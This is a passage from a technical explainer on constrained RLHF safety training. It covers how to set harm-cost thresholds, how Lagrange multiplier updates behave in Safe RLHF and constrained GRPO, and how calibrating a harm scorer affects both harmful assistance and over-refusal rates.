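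Moskovitz and colleagues then moved the thresholds 10% in each direction. Lower thresholds gave faster early progress, but performance levelled off sooner. Higher thresholds made the policy optimize the two rewards past the point where they were useful, which lowered its evaluation score. A 10% error was therefore enough to affect performance, at least in this setting.

The evidence for harm limits is indirect. No reward in the experiment measured harm, and the evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of wording and diversity. The researchers chose those measures because the score would eventually fall as either reward rose, so the peak was partly a result of that choice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same procedure to a reward model built from a language model, with a gold model as the judge. This setup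 is closer to ordinary RLHF, but it still concerns reward rather than harm.

For a cost model, the equivalent test would train a policy to minimise cost alone, save it at intervals and have people label responses from each saved version. The proxy point is the average cost at which the human-judged harm rate stops falling. Setting τ any lower would reduce helpfulness and improve only the cost model's scores. The test requires a lot of training. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find their proxy points. They also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run twice as long, which did well but still needed regular access to the evaluation score.

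### A threshold test in Primal-Dual DPO

Du and colleagues provide a direct test of several cost thresholds. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. The version that adapts λ starts from a policy already trained with λ fixed at 2 and continues for only 20 steps, with a batch size of 16. They scored the results with a reward model and a cost model from Safe RLHF:

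| Threshold | Average cost | Average reward | Change in cost from 1.495 | Change in reward from 1.495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 | −5.52 | −2.37 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 | +1.49 | +5.71 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 | +2.58 | +11.62 |

As expected, looser limits gave more harm and more reward. Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 as a good compromise, although the resulting policy had an average cost well on the harmful side of zero.

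The measured costs are far from the thresholds. One reason is that training used a "unified" cost model to update λ, while evaluation used an earlier one to score the finished policy. A threshold of 1.495 on one model's scale has no fixed equivalent on the other's, so the table cannot show whether any of the four policies met its limit.

The sizes of the changes are also suspicious. Loosening the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 raised reward by 5.71. The correct λ is the rate at which the objective improves as the threshold loosens. Du and colleagues capped λ at 10, so if the correct value was below that cap, loosening the threshold by 0.005 should improve the objective by at most 0.05. The training run also could not have reliably distinguished the two thresholds, because it estimated cost from a window of 128 values. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 4, the average of 128 has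 a standard error of about 0.35, or 70 times the gap between the thresholds.

The trade-off in Du and colleagues' results also runs in an odd direction. In the worked example, each further unit of harm reduction lowers reward by more than the last, with reward falling by about 0.25 per unit between τ = 0 and −2 and by 0.46 per unit between −2 and −3. In Du and colleagues' results, tightening the threshold from 1.6 to 1.5 lowered reward by 5.4 points per unit, while tightening it from 1.495 to 1.4 lowered reward by only 0.4 points per unit. These runs probably stopped well short of the best policy for each threshold. Each setting was also run only once, so random variation could explain much of the table.

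A policy trained with λ fixed at 3 had an average cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14, better on both measures than three of the four adaptive settings. The fourth, 1.6, had a reward 1.5 points higher than the fixed policy's, but its cost was more than 16 points higher. These results conflict with the paper's main comparison, where the adaptive version clearly outperforms a rival method that the fixed-λ versions only match, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ablation shows that nearby settings can produce very different outcomes, but it is poor evidence for 1.495 or any other particular value.

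### Thresholds that no policy can meet

In the worked example, a policy that always refuses has an average cost of −5, and no policy can go lower, so a threshold of −6 is infeasible. Every policy exceeds that threshold by at least 1. If each update adds 0.01 times the violation to λ, then λ rises by at least 0.01 per update. After 1,000 updates it has risen by at least 10, and it keeps rising for as long as training continues.

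Thresholds close to the edge of the feasible range cause a milder version of the same problem. The required λ is 2.25 at τ = −4.9 and 3.03 at τ = −4.99, and at exactly −5 no finite λ is large enough. At λ = 2.25 the policy refuses 97% of the time. A run with an infeasible threshold can look successful to someone who watches only the harm rate, because the policy becomes very safe by refusing. The clearest sign of an infeasible threshold is that λ keeps rising after average cost has stopped falling.

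It is possible to estimate how large λ should get. Du and colleagues use a bound based on a policy, π_safe, that stays strictly below the threshold, such as a model that refuses harmful questions. Write f for the objective, reward minus the KL penalty. At the correct multiplier λ*, no policy can have a higher Lagrangian than the optimal policy, which implies:

λ* ≤ (f(π*) − f(π_safe))/(τ − E_safe[c])

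The denominator is the margin by which the safe policy meets the harm limit. The developer does not know f(π*) before training, but a policy trained without the harm limit has an objective at least as high, so its objective can replace f(π*) in the bound. In the example, that objective is 2.57, while constant refusal has an objective of −2.30. With τ = −3, the margin is 2, so λ* can be at most 4.87/2, or about 2.4. Its true value is 0.927. As τ approaches −5, the margin approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. Du and colleagues treat the bound as a setting to tune.

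A threshold can also be feasible in theory but unreachable in practice. If the reference model refused once in 10,000 responses instead of once in ten, the λ needed for τ = −3 would rise from 0.93 to about 3.2. The policy would also rarely refuse during training, so it would have few chances to learn that refusing lowers the cost.

With several constraints, each threshold may be achievable on its own but not in combination with the others. Moskovitz and colleagues ran into this when their automatic search proposed pairs of thresholds such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They solved it by starting the search near the scores of the untrained policy and giving each pair at most an eighth of the training steps.

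### How the mix of prompts changes the limit

The average in the constraint runs over prompts as well as responses, so ordinary prompts can use up most of the limit's force. Suppose the developer adds everyday questions to the worked example, and every answer to them costs −4. With τ = −2 over the whole mix, the dangerous prompts are allowed the following:

| Share of everyday prompts | Average cost allowed on dangerous prompts | Harmful answers to dangerous prompts |
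|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 35.7% |
| 75% | 4 | 76.7% |

With the same threshold and cost model, the limit has no effect when three-quarters of the prompts are everyday ones. The policy that maximises reward alone already has an average cost of 0.25·2.58 − 0.75·4 = −2.36, so λ falls to zero and the policy answers most dangerous requests.

A developer who sets τ on a balanced mix of prompts and then adds more hostile ones unintentionally makes the limit stricter, and may make it impossible to meet. Dai and colleagues changed the mix every round, so their threshold of −3 in the third round was a different requirement from −3 in the second.

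The simplest remedy is to compute the constraint only over prompts that could lead to harm, while still using everyday prompts for the reward. Huang and colleagues' formulation also allows several constraints, so each group of prompts could have its own limit and multiplier. Limits can even be set for individual prompts, but this makes the training problem harder.

### A procedure for choosing and checking τ

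1. **Fix the prompts first.** Decide which prompts count towards the limit and keep their proportions constant. If the mix has to change, choose τ again.

2. **Measure what typical responses cost.** Sample several responses to each prompt from the reference model and have people sort them into harmful answers, good safe answers and refusals. Record the average cost of each group. Correct any constant error in the cost model before going on.

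3. **Find the range in which τ does anything.** The upper end is the average cost of a policy trained on reward alone, since any looser limit has no effect. For the lower end, take the cheapest response to each prompt, including a standard refusal, and average those costs. A threshold near that lower end will produce a policy that mostly refuses.

4. **Start near the cost of good safe answers.** Reweight the sampled responses by exp((r − λc)/β) for a range of λ values, and work out the average cost and the shares of harmful answers and refusals at each. If the harmful share is still too high at this starting point, a lower τ will buy the rest of the reduction partly with refusals. It may be better to improve the cost model or limit the rate instead.

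5. **Train at the chosen value and on either side of it.** Space the thresholds further apart than the sampling error in average cost, and repeat at least one setting with a different random seed. If the results jump around or change in the wrong direction, the runs are too short or too noisy to choose between thresholds.

6. **Check the finished policy on new prompts.** Use the same cost model as in training to see whether the policy met the limit, and human labels to see whether harm really fell. A λ near zero means the limit was too loose to matter, while one stuck at its ceiling suggests that it was infeasible. Count refusals separately on dangerous and legitimate requests, because average cost alone can't distinguish a policy that answers safely from one that has stopped answering.

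## Updating the policy and the multiplier in Safe RLHF

Once the cost model and threshold are ready, Dai and colleagues train the policy with PPO and adjust λ after each policy update. The loop uses the policy, a frozen reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and two value estimators that predict reward and cost.

### One training step

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in the batch. It samples at temperature 1.2, which gives unlikely words a somewhat better chance than the usual setting of 1 and so produces more varied responses.

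2. The reward model and the cost model each give every response one score. Both scores arrive at the last token, and earlier tokens get zero.

3. At each token the procedure computes ℓ = log(π/π_ref), the token's contribution to the KL charge. It subtracts half the charge from the reward and adds the other half to the cost:

   r̂ = r − (β/2)·ℓ

   ĉ = c + (β/2)·ℓ

4. The value estimators turn these into two advantages per token, A_r and A_c. An advantage measures how much higher the reward or cost turned out than the estimator expected. This step spreads the credit for a single final score over the words that led to it.

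5. The policy takes a PPO step that raises the reward term and lowers the cost term, with both divided by 1 + λ:

   maximise (reward term − λ·cost term)/(1 + λ) − γ·(supervised loss)

The supervised loss, weighted by γ, trains the policy on the Alpaca instruction data at the same time, so that the policy keeps its general abilities. Dai and colleagues used this data in place of the original pre-training text, which they couldn't access.

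6. The new costs enter a moving average, which estimates the policy's current average cost. A single batch would be too noisy.

7. The multiplier changes according to the violation, meaning the moving average minus τ:

   ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(violation)

   Here α is the multiplier's step size.

The moving average makes λ slower to react. Suppose the average covers the last ten batches, and the policy's average cost drops suddenly from 2 above the limit to 2 below. The moving average stays above the limit for four more batches, so λ keeps rising even though the policy already meets the limit. This delay is one cause of the oscillation that later work tries to reduce.

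### What dividing by 1 + λ does

Without the division, a large λ would make the whole policy update larger. At λ = 9 the cost term alone would have nine times the weight of the reward term. After the division the two weights always add up to 1:

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 14% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |

The supervised loss sits outside the division, so its influence relative to the other two terms stays the same as λ changes.

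Dai and colleagues split the KL charge because of this division. Combining the two adjusted scores gives:

(r̂ − λ·ĉ)/(1 + λ) = (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·ℓ

The KL penalty has a weight of β/2 at every λ. If the whole penalty were applied to the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), which at β = 0.1 falls from 0.05 at λ = 1 to about 0.014 at λ = 6. The KL penalty would then do least to keep the policy close to the reference model when the harm penalty was strongest.

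The split also changes which policy is optimal. Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + λ gives r − λc minus a KL penalty with coefficient β(1 + λ)/2. The formula for the optimal policy in the background section still holds with this coefficient in place of β. With β = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.075 at λ = 0.5 and 0.35 at λ = 6. Raising λ therefore penalises harm more and also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

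Even an infinite λ therefore has a limited effect. As λ grows, the factor applied to each response approaches exp(−2c/β). In the three-response example used to compare thresholds, with β = 1, the average cost could not go below about −4.97, so a threshold of −4.99, which was barely feasible before, becomes impossible to meet. At β = 0.1, the limit would hardly matter in that example.

Splitting the KL penalty also complicates the comparison with fixed weighting. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary RLHF reward, which includes the full KL penalty, then training with a fixed weight of 2 and with a multiplier of 2 would have different optimal policies. The effective KL coefficient would be 0.1 with the fixed weight and 0.15 with the multiplier, and the two would match only at λ = 1.

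### How the logarithmic update behaves

The usual update rule for λ is additive, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives it in that form. Dai and colleagues instead take a gradient step on ln λ. Their rule has an extra λ on the right-hand side because, by the chain rule, the derivative of λ·(violation) with respect to ln λ is λ·(violation).

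Written for λ itself, the rule is:

λ_new = λ·exp(α·λ·(violation))

An exponential is always positive, so λ stays above zero without a reset. But for small steps, λ now changes by about α·λ²·(violation), so the step size depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.1 the step is about a hundredth of the additive step, and at λ = 10 it is about a hundred times as large as the additive step.

Take the second round's settings, τ = −3 and α = 0.04, and suppose the average cost stays at −1. The violation is 2. From λ = 0.5, the first update multiplies λ by exp(0.04·0.5·2) = exp(0.04), giving 0.52. The path is easier to follow through the reciprocal:

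1/λ_new = (1/λ)·exp(−α·λ·(violation)) ≈ 1/λ − α·(violation)

Each update lowers 1/λ by about 0.08. If λ starts at 0.5, 1/λ starts at 2, and λ reaches 1 after about 12 or 13 updates. If λ starts at 0.01, 1/λ starts at 100 and has to fall by 99, so λ takes about 1,240 updates to reach 1. The additive rule would raise λ from 0.01 to 1 in 13 updates.

The straight line also leads to trouble at the other end. Starting from 2 and falling by 0.08 a time, 1/λ would reach zero after 25 updates, and λ would be infinite. The actual rule takes discrete steps and gets there slightly later:

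| Updates | λ, logarithmic rule | λ, additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 13 | 1.01 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 2.42 |
| 26 | 19 | 2.58 |
| 27 | 88 | 2.66 |
| 28 | about 100,000 | 2.74 |

In a normal run, the cost would fall as λ rose, and the violation would shrink before λ grew that large. An infeasible threshold or a policy that learns slowly could make the violation last long enough for λ to reach that value.

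The jump in λ from 88 to 100,000 barely affects the policy directly, because the cost term already has about 99% of the weight at 88. The problem arises once the policy meets the limit. At λ = 100,000, an average cost 0.01 below the threshold multiplies λ by exp(−40), which reduces it to less than 10⁻¹². λ would then take trillions of updates to recover, so the run would in effect have no harm penalty for the rest of training.

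A ceiling on λ prevents this. It should be above the largest multiplier the constraint is likely to need, and the bound discussed with infeasible thresholds gives a rough estimate of that. Unless rewards vary much more than costs do, there is usually little to gain from setting the ceiling far above 10 or 20, where the cost term already has over 90% of the weight.

A floor on λ is also useful. When the policy is within the limit, 1/λ rises in the same almost linear way. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 below the threshold, λ takes about 225 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1. If the average cost then rises to 1 above the threshold, λ needs about as many updates to return to 1. A developer can also drop the extra λ from the rule and use ln λ_new = ln λ + α·(violation). This keeps λ positive, but a given violation then changes λ by the same percentage whatever its current value. In the example,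 λ would go from 0.01 to 1 in 58 updates.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and found that simple multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They used the additive rule and kept λ between zero and a fixed maximum. The final policy's win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed at about 70% across different starting values of λ, whereas results with a fixed weight depended strongly on its value.

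That result is encouraging for the capped additive rule, under which λ can quickly move away from a bad starting value. It doesn't apply to the logarithmic rule. With that rule, a developer who cautiously starts λ at 0.01 could finish training before the penalty has any noticeable effect.

### Settings for the three rounds

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
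| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supervised loss coefficient γ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO clip range ε | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy learning rate | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate schedule | cosine | constant | constant |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The change in λ is about α·λ²·(violation), so the size of an update depends on λ as well as α. In round one, the first update moves λ by about 0.01 for each unit of violation. In round two, α is four times as large but the initial λ² is a quarter as large, so the first update is the same size. In round three, the first update is four times as large as in round one. Anyone copying these settings should choose α and the initial λ together.

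Reducing γ, the weight on the supervised loss, from 8 to 1 makes sense because the reference model changes. In the first round, the KL penalty and the supervised loss both pull the policy towards Alpaca-7B, which was trained on the same instruction data that the supervised loss uses. From the second round, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the safer policy from the previous round, while the supervised loss still uses the original Alpaca data. A large γ could then undo some of the earlier safety training.

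In round one, a cosine schedule lowers the policy's learning rate during training, but the listed settings include no similar schedule for α. Late in the round, λ could therefore keep changing at its full learning rate while the policy adapted to it more and more slowly.

### A problem with the printed clipping

PPO compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the response was written. Call this ratio ρ. For rewards, the clipped term is:

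min(ρ·A_r, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1)·A_r)

If a token has a positive advantage, making it more likely increases the objective, but only until ρ reaches 1.1. Beyond that the term is constant, so its gradient is zero. If the token has instead become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update can raise the token's probability again.

Dai and colleagues print the same minimum for the cost, but this term should take the maximum because the policy is trained to lower the cost. The minimum reverses the intended effect of clipping. It removes the gradient when a costly token has become more likely and keeps it when the token has already become much less likely.

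For example, a token with A_r = 1 and A_c = 2 at λ = 1 has a combined advantage of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the policy update should make it less likely.

| Ratio ρ | Combine advantages, then clip | Clip separately, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | no push | downward push |
| 1.0 | downward push | downward push |
| 1.3 | downward push | no push |

The printed version keeps lowering the high-cost token's probability at a ratio of 0.8, when the token is already 20% less likely, but does nothing at 1.3, when it has become 30% more likely. The same reversal affects tokens with unusually low costs, such as the opening words of a refusal, which can keep gaining probability past PPO's intended limit. The problem grows with λ because more of the update comes from the cost term.

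It does no harm while ρ is close to 1, as on the first update after the policy generates a batch of responses, but it matters when several updates reuse the same batch.

Combining the advantages before clipping avoids the problem, because the policy then has a single quantity to increase and ordinary PPO clipping applies. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* describes this approach for its version of PPO, using (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ), and the example code in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* does the same. FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, clips the reward term but leaves the ratio in the cost term unclipped. This keeps the corrective gradient that the printed formula loses, but doesn't limit how far the cost term can change a token's probability.

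The minimum may just be a misprint. The appendix also prints the supervised loss without the logarithm that such a loss normally has. The account given here follows the paper's equations without a comparison against the code that Dai and colleagues released, and the two may differ. Anyone who reuses the code should find out three things before training:

- Does it combine the advantages before clipping? If not, check whether the cost term uses a maximum.
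- Does it cap λ? The settings listed in the paper include no cap.
- When do the updates to λ begin? The paper lists no delay, but a short one would give the moving average time to fill and the cost estimator time to learn.

### What to log during a run

Average reward and average cost are not enough to diagnose a run. A useful log also covers the multiplier and the parts of the policy update:

| Quantity | Healthy pattern | Warning sign |
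|---|---|---|
| Average cost, for the latest batch and as a moving average | Falls to τ and stays near it | The batch average is well below τ while the moving average is still above it |
| λ, on a logarithmic scale | Rises, peaks, then settles | Keeps rising after cost has stopped falling, or drops close to zero |
| Share of responses with positive cost | Falls along with average cost | Stays level while average cost falls |
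| Average reward | Recovers after any early dip | Keeps falling while cost is steady |
| KL from the reference model | Rises, then levels off | Jumps suddenly |
| Share of tokens outside the clip range | Small and steady | Grows as λ rises |
| Errors of the two value estimators | Fall early in training | The cost estimator's error stays high |
| Refusals on a fixed set of ordinary requests | Steady | Increase as λ rises |

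The third row shows when safe responses are offsetting harmful ones. The cost figures also depend on how the policy samples. Dai and colleagues trained at temperature 1.2 but used greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token, for their model-based evaluation. Average cost is therefore worth measuring from time to time with the sampling settings users will get.

Plotting 1/λ is a simple way to check the code. Under the logarithmic rule, 1/λ should change by about −α times the violation at each update, as long as the steps are small. With α = 0.04 and a violation of 2, it should fall by about 0.08 per update. If it rises instead, the sign of the violation is probably wrong. If it stays flat while the violation is positive, λ has reached a cap or its updates haven't started.

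Whatever the step size, λ should also peak just as the moving average of cost falls below τ, because the violation changes sign there. A peak at any other point suggests that λ is capped or the threshold is wrong.

Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of cost over about 300 steps of the first round, when the limit was 0. They use the plot to show that λ shrinks once the policy meets the constraint, which avoids pushing harmlessness too far. The λ axis extends to 6, and the cost axis runs from 2 down to −6. If the axes fit the data closely, λ rose to several times its starting value of 1, and average cost fell well below the limit.

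The update rule makes such a rise plausible. For λ to go from 1 to 6, 1/λ has to fall by 0.83. At α = 0.01, this takes a total violation of about 83, such as 42 steps at an average cost of 2. An average cost near −6 would be less reassuring, because it would mean that λ had stayed high after the policy was already safe enough, and that the policy had probably lost some helpfulness for extra safety that wasn't required.

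In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues describe a similar run in more detail. The starting model exceeded the cost limit, so λ quickly rose to its maximum and stayed there while harmful responses became rarer. Then λ, reward and cost all fluctuated, with cost close to the limit. Finally, reward and cost levelled off, and λ declined to zero.

A fall in λ to zero is a good sign only if the cost limit no longer binds. To check this, a developer should continue training for a while with the policy's learning rate unchanged. If average cost starts to climb again, λ had not yet reached the right value.

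## Using a multiplier with group-relative training

Safe RLHF trains the policy with PPO, which needs one value estimator for reward and another for cost. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs neither, because it samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others. A harm limit can be added by subtracting the cost, multiplied by λ, from the reward and running GRPO as usual. However, GRPO's scaling step can remove the multiplier λ from the policy update, in which case changing λ has no effect on the policy.

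### How the multiplier cancels

GRPO turns the rewards for one prompt's responses into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a standard deviation of 1, whatever the scale of the rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that this scaling has repeatedly made training more stable and sample-efficient, so developers have a good reason to keep it.

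Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows what the scaling does to a harm penalty. Let p_i be a scorer's probability that response i gives real help with a harmful request. On harmful prompts the basic reward is 1 − p_i, and the penalty subtracts a further λ·p_i:

r_i = 1 − p_i − λ·p_i = 1 − (1 + λ)·p_i

The factor (1 + λ) then appears in both parts of the advantage:

r_i − mean(r) = −(1 + λ)·(p_i − mean(p))

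std(r) = (1 + λ)·std(p)

Dividing the first by the second leaves A_i = −(p_i − mean(p))/std(p), which does not contain λ. Four invented responses show the same thing in numbers:

| Harm probability | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 3 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 3 | Undivided, λ = 0 | Undivided, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
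| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The rewards are four times as spread out at λ = 3, but the standard deviation is also four times as large (0.89 instead of 0.22), so dividing by it gives identical advantages. The last two columns subtract the mean without dividing, so the multiplier still affects the advantages.

The cancellation is complete here because the reward and the penalty both depend on the same score. If harmful prompts had a separate helpfulness reward, as in Safe RLHF, λ would still shift the balance between helpfulness and harm within a group. But it could not make the group's advantages larger overall, so it could not give harmful prompts more influence than everyday ones.

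*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes an algorithm with this flaw, "Safety-GRPO", which uses −λ·c as the whole reward and then standardises it within the group. With one constraint, every positive λ gives practically the same advantages, so the multiplier only turns the cost on or off, although it was supposed to set how strongly the cost counts against the KL penalty. The paper's experiments cover maths and trivia questions and do not test Safety-GRPO.

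### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the more general case, in which reward and cost are different signals. If the developer combines them first and standardises afterwards, both signals share one denominator, std(r − λc), which itself depends on λ. The weight that actually applies to the standardised cost is:

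effective weight on cost = λ·std(c)/std(r − λc)

The weight on the standardised reward is std(r)/std(r − λc). Suppose that in one group the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the costs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated:

| λ | Effective weight on reward | Effective weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Raising λ from 1 to 8 multiplies the cost weight by less than four and cuts the reward weight by more than half. A group with different spreads would get different weights from the same λ.

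Their repair is to standardise reward and cost separately and combine them afterwards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r) − λ·(c_i − mean(c))/std(c)

Now λ multiplies only the cost term. In the four-response example, where the reward is 1 minus the cost, the advantages at λ = 3 are four times as large as at λ = 0, as they should be. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a Lagrangian version of GRPO that uses the same order of operations.

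Standardising reward and cost separately changes the trade-off that the Lagrangian describes. It alters the ratio between a point of reward and a point of cost inside each group, so λ no longer has its meaning as a shadow price. Combining reward and cost before standardising keeps the correct ratio within a group, and the distortion arises when training adds up groups with different denominators. Standardising separately also magnifies trivial differences. Costs of 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016 get the same standardised values as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective and defend it on its results.

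Nor can the repair help when every response in a group has the same cost. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, give such cases as a reason for standardising separately, but subtracting the mean from identical costs leaves zero either way. Training on harm needs prompts that the policy answers harmfully on some attempts and safely on others. (Their own constraints concern whether a model's reasoning matches its answer and the image it is describing.)

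Girgis and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, an agent in a simulated grid had to reach a goal while limiting lava contact and low battery to 1% each. Combining the signals before standardising them pushed both rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent learned the main task less reliably. Standardising them separately let the agent use the risk it was allowed. The second test was driving, with limits on collisions and on leaving the road or its direction of travel. The third was school maths, where the model had to keep its answers short without becoming less accurate.

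| Test | Combined first | Standardised separately | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Correct maths answers, 1.5B model | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct maths answers, 3B model | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Correct maths answers, 7B model | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate standardisation did better than combining first in every comparison and, without using a value estimator, roughly matched or beat PPO. In the maths runs, the required accuracy was 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. The policies met it on the training questions but fell short on the test questions, so a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

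None of these tests involved harmful requests. A program checked for each violation, whereas a harm limit depends on a learned scorer, which creates a second problem.

### Two limits and three end states

Han trains vision-language models, which take an image and text, and limits two rates. Average harmful assistance on harmful prompts must stay at or below τ_h, and average refusal on benign prompts must stay at or below τ_r. The training data determines which prompts are harmful. This avoids two problems with Safe RLHF's threshold. Everyday prompts cannot lower the average that the harm limit applies to, and very safe responses cannot offset harmful ones by more than their share of a rate.

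The scorer takes the request and the response and outputs probabilities for yes-or-no questions. For harmful prompts, the only question is whether the response gives actionable help. For benign prompts, the questions are whether the response refuses and whether it usefully addresses the request, and the basic reward is 65% usefulness and 35% not refusing. Each limit has its own multiplier, which follows the additive rule after every training step, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10. A moving average of the scores estimates each rate.

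As with Safe RLHF's cost model, scores that rank responses correctly are enough for comparing responses to one prompt, but setting the multiplier also requires the average score to be correct.

Let h be the true rate and b the scorer's bias, so that the average score is h + b. The multiplier stops moving in one of three states:

| End state | Multiplier | True rate h |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | between 0 and the cap | equal to τ − b |
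| Switched off | 0 | at or below τ − b |
| Saturated | at the cap | at or above τ − b |

A small bias therefore shifts the limit, as a misplaced zero point in a cost model does, but a larger bias can stop the limit from having any effect.

Given one harmful and one harmless response, Han's main scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter open model, scored the harmful one higher 84–90% of the time. But it overestimated the refusal rate on benign prompts by 0.16, with an average refusal probability of 0.18 against a labelled rate of 0.02. Under a limit of 0.10, the multiplier could settle only if the true refusal rate were 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible.

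The refusal multiplier therefore has to rise. A steady reading of 0.18 is 0.08 over the limit, which adds 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over an 80-step run. In one run the multiplier reached 2.8, although the policy was refusing only about 2% of benign requests. At that pace it would have needed about 250 steps to reach the cap. The growing penalty on refusals also worked against the harm limit, which should encourage the policy to refuse harmful requests.

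Han tested the theory by distorting the scores from a different scorer, Jev, which TypeSafe AI built to answer such questions with probabilities. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 preserves the ranking but turns 0.05 into 0.41. With this distortion, both multipliers rose to the cap in all three seeds. Cubing the probabilities instead made harm look rare, and both multipliers fell to zero in all three seeds. Harm on held-out prompts then averaged 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores. It averaged 7.1% when the multipliers were at the cap, but that result was set by the cap rather than the limit.

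### Calibrating the scorer

The remedy is similar to correcting a cost model's zero point. Han collected about 200 labels per question on responses to training prompts, then used them to fit an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases, from raw scores to labelled rates. On held-out labels, the map reduced the bias to about 0.01.

The penalty and the multiplier update use the mapped score, while the basic reward uses the raw score. The staircase map gives many different scores the same value, so using it everywhere would erase differences between responses that the policy needs to learn from. When Han also used the mapped score in the basic reward, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in a one-seed test with Jev.

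For the main experiment, Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-2B, for 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt. The 120 harmful training prompts came from a pool of 598, chosen because the starting model's four responses to each included both harmful and harmless ones. Another language model judged responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts from four benchmarks. Both limits were 0.10, and the table gives averages over three seeds:

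| Advantages | Limits | Harm | Over-refusal | Final λ for harm | Final λ for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | none | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Standardised separately | uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Standardised separately | calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| Undivided | none | 13.1% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Undivided | uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% | 2.96 | 2.90 |
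| Undivided | calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.48 | 0.01 |

Both repairs were necessary. Calibrated limits with standard GRPO scaling left harm at 10.2%, no better than training without limits. The harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the harm estimate stayed above the limit. An infeasible limit produces the same pattern, so a developer who sees it should check the advantage formula before loosening the limit.

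Standardising separately gave the lowest harm but moved the policy about twice as far from the reference model in KL as not dividing the advantages did. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch did not work well either, because a large λ then shrinks the advantages of benign prompts.

The best version was safer than standard GRPO in every seed, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in harm was 3.2 to 5.1 points. Harm also fell from 28.9% to 12.8% on HADES, a benchmark not used in training that hides harmful intent in images.

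### What happened to over-refusal

The over-refusal column shows results for 100 held-out benign queries from MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky. Refusals rose from 1.3% under standard GRPO to 4.0% with calibrated limits. Elsewhere, Han says over-refusal stays at or below 2% on 400 benign queries.

The two figures are compatible if the 400 queries are these 100 plus 300 safe queries from another benchmark, MSSBench, which seems to be the case. The refusal rate on those 300 was below 1%, or at most two refusals. With the four refusals in the first 100 (4.0%), that makes at most six in 400, or 1.5%. The 300 added queries are easier and lower the overall rate, so the 4.0% is more informative.

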